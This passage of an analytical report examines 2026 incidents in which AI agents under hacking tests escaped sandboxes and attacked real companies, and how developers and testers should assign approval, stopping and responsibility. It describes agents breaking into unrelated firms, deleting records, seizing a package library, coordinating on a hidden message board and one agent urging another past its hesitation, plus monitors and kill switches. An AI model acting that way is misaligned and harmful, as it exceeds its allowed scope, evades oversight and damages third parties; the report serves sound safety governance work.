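These rates are rough, since one event in 35 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 15%. The two models may also have faced different conditions. The Hacker News makes this point about the number of actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol, and notes that these are counts, not rates. Dividing by the number of runs gives a rate but doesn't correct for any difference in conditions.

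To see what a rate means for a whole campaign, suppose that every run has the same chance, *p*, of going out of bounds, and that the runs do not affect one another. The chance that one run stays within bounds is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* runs do so is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one goes out of bounds is whatever is left:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At Sol's rate, a single run has a 3% chance of an out-of-scope action, but a campaign of 35 runs has a 64% chance of at least one.

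The same thing happens at much lower rates. In Anthropic's July review, the rate was 6 in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A person approving a single run at that rate could reasonably ignore the risk. The table shows how the risk changes as the campaign grows.

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% |
| 100 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 35% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

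The formula can also be used to calculate how many runs to allow for a given level of risk. At this rate, the person signing can approve 236 runs if they will accept no more than a 1% chance of an incident, or about 1,200 if they will accept 5%.

These figures can't be applied directly to another campaign, because real runs affect one another. AISI's agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left, so one run going wrong made it easier for the next to go wrong. Runs also share equipment, and so share any mistake in its setup. In a later, wider search by Anthropic, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts and found four incidents and nothing else as serious. All four came from tests built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

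An invented example shows how much a mistake shared by every run matters. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance that a tester has left a connection open, and that each run on an open connection has a one in 1,000 chance of an incident. The average rate is then one in 20,000 per run. For 10,000 runs, the formula, which treats runs as independent, gives a 39% chance of at least one incident. The true chance is about 5%, because incidents can happen only if the connection is open, but in that case there would be about ten of them on average. The formula therefore overstates the chance of any incident and understates how many there could be. Halving the number of runs would barely change the 5%, whereas checking the connection beforehand could remove most of it.

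Conditions also differed between the two organisations, not least because Anthropic's models had instructions that described a simulation with no internet access. Some of the 141,006 runs had no working connection and could hardly have reached a stranger. Including them lowers the average, so the rate among connected runs must have been higher than 6 in 141,006. A tester planning a campaign with internet access would need that higher rate, for a model of similar ability and a similar task.

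### When permission should lapse

A tester could seek permission for each run, for a whole campaign, or for any model up to a certain level of capability. Approving each run gives the closest control, but approvers who sign hundreds of forms a week soon stop reading them. Individual approval is better reserved for unusual cases, such as a run with an open internet connection.

Permission for a whole campaign fits the risk better than permission for each run. The runs share a network, instructions and a monitoring system, so one person can check all of these before the first run starts. That person can also see how many runs are planned and judge the total risk.

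Granting permission by capability level would save the most paperwork, but a tester often doesn't know a model's level until the test is over. Zero Energy shows how large a step between models can be. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the range every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security. Limits based on Sol's failures would have been badly wrong for the newer models from the first run.

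The person who approves a test campaign can write down what they assume the model cannot do, and the permission ends if that assumption proves false. A new model should start with a small batch of tests in a sealed network, on the assumption that it is more capable than the last one. A larger computing budget should also count as a change, since AISI has found that raising computing limits changes how capable a model appears.

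Events elsewhere can also undermine the assumption. If AISI's permission for internet access had been set to lapse whenever another tester reported that its models had attacked outsiders, OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July would have ended it four days before the first out-of-scope action. AISI might still have renewed the permission on the grounds that OpenAI's models had broken out of a sandbox, which AISI's had no need to do, but someone would have had to give that reason under their own name.

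Some changes will trigger none of these conditions, so a permission also needs an expiry date. On AISI's tests, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, so a permission that lasts a year could cover models far more capable than its signatory had in mind. The reasonable duration depends on what the agent can reach. A few months may be fine if the agent is on a sealed network that staff check every day, but if it has an open connection, the permission should last only days.

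Frequent renewal takes time, and governments want results quickly. AISI's six-day turnaround on Mythos Preview left little time for committees. But a renewal can be short if nothing has changed, and the tester can settle most of the conditions before a new model arrives.

The default when nobody acts may matter more than a permission's exact expiry date. AISI's internet connection stayed open in July because no one had decided to close it. By October, Anthropic had restricted live internet access across its internal tests until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable, and OpenAI had adopted a similar rule for training its most advanced models. Under those rules, the connection stays closed if nobody makes a decision. Test runs should likewise stop when a permission expires and nobody renews it.

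## Dividing responsibility between developer, tester and host

Turning internet access off by default protects third parties only if someone checks that it is off. In the tests that Irregular hosted for Anthropic, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected, and neither company noticed for months.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day, it had found three incidents in six runs.

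In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with a matching name and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database of live data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

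The review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant runs, and the agent missed a batch that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR. That brought the total to seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

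Nobody stepped in during those hours. Anthropic wrote in July that neither company had known about the open connection. It also listed precautions that could have helped, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live and reading the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards.

### The same fault at other developers

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that its models were involved too. OpenAI (2026) wrote that one of its models had broken into a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. On 5 August, Meta disclosed a similar case, in which a model instructed to hack a fictitious company broke into a real one with the same name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Google was the last to disclose, in September. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing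 environment and hacked three companies*, its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that these events are a lesson about managing a supplier, because they all involved one supplier's faulty environment. They would have been a lesson about what models can do if four companies had separately lost control of four models.

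The faulty environment explains how the models reached strangers' systems, but not why they behaved differently once there. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases after identifying the systems as real. Opus 4.7 also identified its target as real, but continued.

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, attributes the incidents to a single configuration error. If he is right, the error dates from January or earlier, and four of the world's largest AI developers used the environment without noticing the error until Anthropic's July review.

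### What Irregular disclosed

Irregular published *Addressing Recent Incidents* in August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had made their own disclosures. It treats all the cases as one issue arising from a single test scenario, which measured whether a model could help a malicious employee access sensitive data in a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company, and their background check missed a real domain that matched it.

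Irregular said incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The incidents usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps, which made them harder to spot. Irregular also said the work involves at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours.

The claim of a single scenario does not fit Anthropic's account, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. Lahav's later explanation fits better. He says in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* that many tests run in the same operating environment, and that the error was in that environment.

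Security specialists were unimpressed with Irregular's account. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the company did not say how many incidents there were in total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. This distinction matters for responsibility because every company that a model broke into suffered its own intrusion, even if Irregular had only one fault to repair.

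Woodward also found three competing explanations for the matching name: staff had made an oversight, the domain was too obscure to find, or it had come into use after the engineers designed the test. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names would directly address only the last. The post gave no dates and did not name anyone in charge of the repairs, and Woodward said that nothing in it "is falsifiable by an outside reader."

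Irregular had some reason to hold back, since its audit was still running and it said it had waited for its customers to finish their own disclosures. But each developer knows only about its own models, so if Irregular doesn't publish the total number of incidents across all its customers, probably nobody else can.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result, because each can truthfully point to somebody else's part in it. Thompson was writing about governments, but a test split between companies has the same difficulty.

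Irregular controlled the network, while Anthropic supplied the model and its instructions. Omer Nevo, Irregular's chief technology officer, told Globes that his company could not see Anthropic's instructions. He blamed the incident with the malicious package on "a combination of our environment and Anthropic's". Anthropic did not know how the machines were set up. Only someone who could see both the instructions and the network would have noticed that they contradicted each other.

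Each company could give a reason for not checking. Anthropic could assume that a specialist firm had sealed its own test machines. Irregular considers internet access critical for some realistic tests, so it may have assumed that a customer who needed a sealed network would confirm it. This is a guess, because neither company's account of the "misunderstanding" explains what each side believed. Meta, Google and OpenAI could assume that Irregular's other demanding customers had already asked every obvious question.

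Anthropic's excuse is better than Irregular's. Irregular ran the machines and could have checked in minutes whether they could reach an outside website. But Anthropic still told its model something as fact without confirming it.

Thompson thought that when many people contribute to an outcome, each should be judged by what they contributed and what they knew or should have known. He rejected both putting all the responsibility on whoever is at the top and spreading it evenly over the group. Applying his standard to a capability test means looking at who did each task.

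### Three ways to assign responsibility

One option is to hold the company that configured the environment responsible, because it can most easily prevent a configuration mistake. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Lahav accepts the error. In November he said that the isolation controls had not been set up for the tests and that Irregular fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Meta also blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

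But Irregular did not train the models, so a host that answers for everything would also answer for a training decision it had no part in. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. It retreated from that view in September, after finding that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic also revealed that it had left some exercises designed to teach models appropriate boundaries out of Mythos 5's training. It had been unsure of their quality, and employees had found the model much more usable without them. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

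A second option is to hold the developer responsible, since it supplied a model with reduced safeguards. The developer knows the model best and can withhold it until satisfied with the test environment. It is also far better able to pay for damage. Irregular had 50 employees in September, so if it were solely liable, it might be unable to pay a victim's claim.

This rule would harm independent testing. A developer responsible for everything a tester did would want to control the tester's work, or would stop supplying models. AISI itself chose the network for its July test. If Anthropic had been responsible for that choice, it would have had good reason to demand a veto, and AISI would have been less independent of the company whose model it was testing.

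The remaining option, joint responsibility, best matches the causes of the incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* describes responsibility in such cases as shared between the developer and the tester. In many legal systems, joint liability lets an injured party claim the whole loss from either company and leaves them to settle their shares.

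That helps after the damage, but sharing a duty can make it less likely that anybody carries it out beforehand. Suppose a company with sole responsibility for a connection checks it nine times out of ten, and so misses one open connection in ten. Two companies that each check as often, and independently, will miss only one in 100. But if each relies on the other and checks only half the time, they will miss one in four, which is worse than the single company.

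Joint responsibility therefore works better for compensating harm than for preventing it. Before a test, each task needs one owner and someone else to verify it, and one organisation has to be accountable for the whole test.

### Acting as if responsible alone

Anthropic promised to approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone, which means it will not wait for Irregular to act. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Earlier in the year it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but that effort had missed tests, "and third-party evaluations above all". It also acknowledged that, for most tests, it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

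The promise covers the repairs, though, not the harm, and the phrase "as if" falls short of an admission that the responsibility was Anthropic's. In August the company wrote that its internal security had not contributed to the July incidents because they occurred in a third party's environment. That is accurate about Anthropic's own computers, but it fits poorly with the promise.

The blameless approach that Anthropic cited encourages staff to speak freely. It works well inside a company, where managers still have to make sure the repairs are done, but it doesn't determine which of the two companies should compensate a business whose database the model entered.

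Anthropic could not have fixed everything alone, because Google, Meta and OpenAI used the same environment and only Irregular could repair it for all of them. The promise is best read as a working rule for Anthropic's staff, and a good one. It would mean more to outsiders if Anthropic also committed to meeting their claims, whichever partner had made the mistake.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

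After the incidents, Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models. It asked every organisation that tests those models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and had resumed the tests by 31 August. Anthropic says it also follows these practices in its own tests.

By default, tests run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection permitted is to the interface the test software uses to reach the model, and the keys to that interface are kept outside the sandbox. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

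Testers must verify the configuration before every test. Anthropic also wants them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by analysing the configuration and then by trying to escape. This exercise runs under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and the model is told to stop and report if it gets out. Checks like these would very probably have exposed Irregular's open connection.

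Sandbox checks also take time. Anthropic would like testers to probe the sandbox at length before they begin testing, which is hard to fit into 48 to 72 hours. A developer that asks for both thorough checks and quick results has to say which matters more.

Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable. Opus 4.7 and the research model both turned to real companies after failing to reach their fictional targets. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task and couldn't, which suggests that an agent should also have a working way to give up. Anthropic's list does not include this precaution.

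Every prompt must state the scope, including targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. Irregular says its scenario gave models the target's internal addresses. But an agent can know where its target is without knowing what it must leave alone, and none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents set that boundary.

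Anthropic later measured how much a stated boundary helps by replaying parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An instruction at the start of a 34-hour run may therefore have little effect by the end. In *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, cautions against relying solely on prompts.

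The last practice is live monitoring. A monitor that has been given the test's scope must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. Irregular explains that this is difficult because the records of a hacking test are full of attacks, so ordinary security software flags most of what the model is supposed to do. Isolation makes monitoring easier because any connection from a sealed test to an outside address is a fault, whatever the model is doing with it.

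OpenAI promised in August to review its approach to outside testing, including how it agrees on scope, isolation and the conditions for stopping a test.

### Who checks that testers comply

Anthropic's list does not specify who confirms that a tester has kept its commitment. Anthropic can do so as a customer, and can enforce the rules to some extent by taking its business away from Irregular. So far Irregular seems to have suffered no such penalty. Nevo told Globes that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. Keeping a supplier that has learned from a mistake may be sensible, but the consequences are likely to be mild if only customers can impose them and those customers need the supplier's tests to release their models.

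The Next Web points out that Anthropic itself decided when outside testing could resume, and that no independent regulator examines whether test environments are safe. Anthropic had made real changes by then, but it also judged whether they were enough, and it had a commercial interest in restarting. It resumed testing before METR's planned investigation had begun.

American government advice also leaves the decision to the organisation running the test. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST and two security agencies published in October. Under these practices, organisations should use independent external auditors, but they start or resume a test when their own leadership is satisfied.

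Accreditation could provide a more regular check. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that CREST, a non-profit that accredits security firms, has launched a standard for firms that test the security of AI systems. The standard includes an independent assessment of a firm's abilities, to show buyers that the firm has the right expertise and methods. An assessor could also inspect how a firm contains the models it tests, but firms would have little reason to allow this unless developers refused to hire those that didn't.

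Better records would make it easier to trace faulty tests later. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a test's scope can be correct while its environment is wrong, and that every test should leave a "receipt" recording how it was set up. A customer could then find out months later whether its runs had used a faulty configuration. Anthropic lacked such records in August, so its wider search had to start from about 481 million transcripts.

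### How clinical trials handle delegated work

Medical research has a settled rule for work that one organisation hands to another, set out in ICH E6(R3), the current version of the international guideline on good clinical practice. The sponsor is the organisation that initiates a trial, often a drug company. It may delegate tasks to laboratories, data managers and software suppliers, but it keeps ultimate responsibility for the conduct of the trial, the safety of participants and the integrity of the data, as UCSF's *ICH-GCP E6(R3) Service Provider Changes* (2026) explains.

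A laboratory that mixes up its samples is still at fault under this rule, but the sponsor cannot defend itself to a regulator by blaming the laboratory, because supervising the laboratory was the sponsor's job. The sponsor must also be able to prove that it did. The European Medicines Agency has set out the documents and processes sponsors should have in place to demonstrate their oversight of contracted work, according to Citeline's *EMA Updates GCP Guide On Sponsors’ Responsibilities For Overseeing Contracted Tasks*.

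Anthropic would be the sponsor of the tests it commissioned from Irregular. A misunderstanding would not excuse Anthropic, because a sponsor must make sure that its suppliers understand what it needs. Anthropic has promised to act as if it alone were responsible, and doing so would become an ordinary duty. Meta's explanation could not have stopped at Irregular's mistake.

The rule also answers the objection about independent testers, because it makes whoever initiates a test responsible for it. AISI initiated its July test, so it would have been the sponsor. Anthropic and OpenAI would have been more like manufacturers supplying a drug for someone else's trial. They would have had to describe their models honestly, including any dangerous tendencies they knew of, but they would not have needed control over the test.

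Two differences limit the comparison. People who enrol in a trial have agreed to take part, but the companies in these incidents had not. Regulators and ethics committees can also enforce a sponsor's responsibility by refusing, inspecting or halting a trial. A developer could adopt the sponsor's rule to make clear who was responsible, but there would still be no higher authority that could require it to explain its actions.

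### One test, task by task

Suppose Fenwright, the invented developer of Heron 3, wants a test of Heron 4. It hires a testing firm, Pellow, to design and run the test on Calder's computers. Fenwright commissions the test, so it is responsible for the whole test, even if Pellow or Calder makes a mistake. Ruth Hallam signs for Fenwright, and nobody verifies their own work.

| Task | Who decides | Who does it | Who verifies it | Who must be told |
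|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the remaining risk | Hallam | Hallam signs the authorisation | A Fenwright reviewer outside her team | Pellow and Calder |
| Supply the model with its filters off | Hallam | Fenwright's engineers | Pellow confirms the version and the filter settings | Calder |
| Write the task, scope and instructions | Pellow | Pellow | Fenwright reads the full text and solves the task by the intended route | Calder, which also receives the full text |
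| Name the fictional target | Pellow | Pellow | Calder searches for real companies and websites with that name before each batch of runs | Fenwright |
| Seal the network | Hallam | Calder | Pellow tries to connect to the internet from inside before each batch | Fenwright, before the first run |
| Watch the runs | Pellow | Pellow | Fenwright sets off a false alarm to see whether anyone responds | Calder |
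| Record each run's set-up | Fenwright | Calder | Pellow compares a sample of records with the machines | Fenwright, which keeps a copy |
| Respond to an action outside the test | Whoever notices it first | Pellow ends the runs and Calder isolates the machines | Fenwright checks that every run has ended | All three companies and any outsider the agent reached |
| Resume after a fault | Hallam | Whoever caused the fault repairs it | A firm that had no part in the test | Everyone who was told of the fault |

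## Who inside a developer can approve, stop and restart a test

In the plan for Heron 4, Ruth Hallam approves the test and decides when it can restart, while Pellow's staff can stop a run without asking her. Approving, stopping and restarting are separate powers, and a developer needs to decide who holds each one before anything goes wrong.

The people who approve, stop and restart a test have different amounts of time and information. An approver has days to read the plan and can ask for changes, while the person who stops a test may have to decide within a few minutes, based on a single unexplained alert. Whoever restarts the test has to understand what went wrong, usually while colleagues are waiting for results.

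A needless stop wastes computing time and delays a result, but continuing a test for too long can expose strangers' data. It therefore makes sense to let many people stop a test, each on their own authority, and to let very few restart it. NIST already advises penetration testers to stop after an incident and wait for approval to resume.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff investigated signs of trouble and let the tests continue. Two weeks after one of those decisions, the agents broke into Hugging Face.

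### The test and its approval

The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI was running it, with the misuse filters off, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, which only a small number of its staff used, and had trained it to persist with hard problems and work with other agents.

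The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package library that OpenAI hosted on its own network and that could reach the internet. Many research jobs used the same library, so agents in separate tests could all write to it.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI calls this routine testing but does not say who approved the test, or whether anyone had to approve it for the prototype in particular.

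OpenAI made two choices that raised the risk of the test, and an approver would have had good reason to question both. The first was to include 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. ExploitGym says that some of its tasks may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another once they had found a way to communicate. The second choice was to let some agents reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox. A tester looking for the upper limit of a model's ability needs hard tasks and long runs, so neither choice was careless in itself. But OpenAI does not name anyone who accepted the added risk.

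### A sighting in late May

The trouble began during training in May, when agents that were missing a file started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory. The notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, some agents had found a way through the library to the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and saw disallowed internet access.

OpenAI does not identify the team or say whether its members told anyone or could have paused the runs themselves. One team knew in late May, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes more broadly that OpenAI knew. The leaders who handled the next serious incident, on 5 July, did not know about the message board. In a large company, a warning can stay for weeks with people who lack the authority to act on it or don't know they have that authority.

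### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network.

According to OpenAI, the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says instead that they determined this. If they only gave advice, somebody else made the decision, and OpenAI does not say who. It does not give the reasons either. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's report for containing no employee's reasoning at all.

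The responders may have let the test continue because a scan seemed normal in a hacking test and stopping would have thrown away a long run. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they knew about the internet access. But they had just found several agents communicating through a shared service and moving around the network, when each agent should have been working on its own task.

An authorisation like the one for Heron 3 would have ended at that moment, because an agent had reached an unlisted address. To continue the test, the people on call would have had to find someone willing to sign a new permission. Without such a condition, they had to convince themselves to stop the test.

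### The restart of 7 July

The agents kept control of Artifactory for more than a week, until their heavy use made it fail late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident the next day. They found the administrator-level compromise, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt it without the shared login and blocked the flaw the agents had used. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

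Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again through the rebuilt library, and soon afterwards they had a new message board.

The responders had treated the compromise as a security fault and quickly closed the hole, but they did not deal with the agents' tendency to look for holes and pass on what they found. OpenAI had trained the prototype during the weeks when agents had access to both the message board and the internet. It later discovered that training had sometimes rewarded the model for probing its surroundings, which rebuilding a library could not undo.

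OpenAI does not say who approved the restart. It is also unclear whether anyone had formally stopped the tests or whether they just broke when the library failed. This matters because a test that was never formally stopped can resume without anyone's approval once the systems work again.

If somebody had the power to restart the tests, that person could have kept them off for a few more days with little disruption. To see why they should wait, they would have needed to know about the internet access that a team had seen in May and the message board that responders had found on 27 June. The people in charge of the response did not know about the message board, even though it had been found only eight days before the incident of 5 July.

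### From 8 to 19 July

On 10 July, agents looking for the answers to ExploitGym found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. Early the next day, they used the credentials to extract confidential data from the company's servers. By 13 July they had run commands on dozens of those servers, taken full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

Nobody at OpenAI could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody there knew about it. The company had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests, where the reasoning contained plenty for them to detect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent reasoned that it should not attack Hugging Face's real systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent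 took that as authorisation and went ahead, with no person involved in the decision.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, this time about agents inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI writes that it stopped the tests "shortly after investigating the initial alert", but its timeline shows responders beginning to stop them at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and took control of a research cluster. The alert came at five on a Sunday morning in California, which may explain some of the delay. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends, when the people on call are least likely to have a senior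 colleague available.

On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and Willison notes that this is how OpenAI found out it was responsible. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

Even with everyone trying to stop the tests, it took days to stop everything. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every job using the prototype's family of models, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. AISI had far fewer machines to search and ended all its runs within an hour of its own alert that month.

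OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on whether staff should have acted sooner. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says they "should have". Outsiders have little evidence for judging which is right. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the two organisations it invited to analyse the incident, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the sighting in May and the decision of 27 June.

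### Would OpenAI's changes have helped?

OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams respond, and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". It has not published the names or job titles of the people who hold those powers. On 27 June, such rules would have made clear whose decision it was, though that person might well have decided the same. They would have helped more on 7 July if they also specified what an approver must know before restarting a run. Without that requirement, an approver who knew only that engineers had fixed the library would probably have approved the restart.

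OpenAI restarted more carefully after the break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company paused its frontier models' work with code and internet tools, then examined each job separately to decide whether it could resume. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that runs had to meet the new requirements first, and that however long that took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". If OpenAI had applied that standard in the first week of July, the tests would almost certainly not have resumed after two days.

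The same August post introduced a rule that makes stopping the default. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, uncertainty seems to have been treated as a reason to carry on.

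Read strictly, this rule would have stopped the test on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. But a responder who thought scanning was normal in a hacking test might still have called the alert false. OpenAI describes the rule as part of the system that monitors models' reasoning and actions, but the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a conventional security tool, and OpenAI has not said that the 30-minute limit applies to that tool's alerts. If the limit had applied on 19 July, the test would have been paused about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

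Monitoring is the change with the best evidence behind it. OpenAI now requires it for every evaluation or reinforcement-learning run (training by rewarding success) in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company replayed the July activity through the new system, the first alert came around 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay may overstate how well the system works, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with this incident in mind.

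On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. In June, staff had found agents moving around the research network and let the run continue. The monitors can explain why OpenAI noticed sooner in September, but the 11-day halt reflects a change in what its staff were prepared to stop for.

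The last change is a better way to stop tests. In August, OpenAI was developing tools to find and halt tests across the company, and in November it introduced Control Room, which *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes in detail. Each research job must get an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. A stop order takes effect within 35 seconds, and if Control Room fails, no model produces output.

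Control Room would have made no difference on 27 June, when nobody was trying to stop the test. Between 20 and 29 July, it could have saved days of searching for jobs that were still running. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a person or a monitor still has to decide to intervene, and that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many interventions followed false alerts. A stop order also can't remove software that agents have already left on another company's computers, as they did at Hugging Face.

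### What the developers' frameworks cover

Leading developers publish frameworks that set out who decides whether a dangerous model is safe enough, but these frameworks mostly do not specify who can approve a dangerous test.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs before release. The group is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. At the time of the rewrite, the group had a chair and a leadership that rotated every year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

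The framework requires safeguards during development in one case, when a model has "Critical" capabilities, the highest level. This applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis written when the new version appeared, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified what those safeguards would be. The rule also takes effect too late to cover the test that first reveals those capabilities. Sol was rated only "High" in July. In August, OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and then applied its strictest security requirements to work involving that model.

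OpenAI's other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around human oversight. A prototype that OpenAI never meant to release does not clearly fall into either category. The framework commits OpenAI to running models in sandboxes with restricted outbound connections, but it lists this among the measures that protect OpenAI's own models and data from insider threats. It also refers to an incident response plan without saying who may halt a test.

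Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar arrangements in 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for making the policy work. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from that year, records that Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company. At Google DeepMind, internal councils reviewed and approved a response plan when a model reached an "alert threshold" of dangerous capability.

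| Developer | Who decided | Who oversaw or heard about it | What set the process in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 framework) | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee | A planned release, or a Critical capability during development |
| Anthropic (2025) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A model's capabilities, above all before release |
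| Google DeepMind (2025) | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | The same councils | A model reaching an alert threshold |

In all three companies, the process begins with a test result, as it did in the earliest frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that those frameworks set out when a developer must test a model and when it must halt development or deployment. The tests were meant to measure danger. At the time, a model that misbehaved in a test could do little damage, so developers had little reason to write rules for tests that were themselves dangerous.

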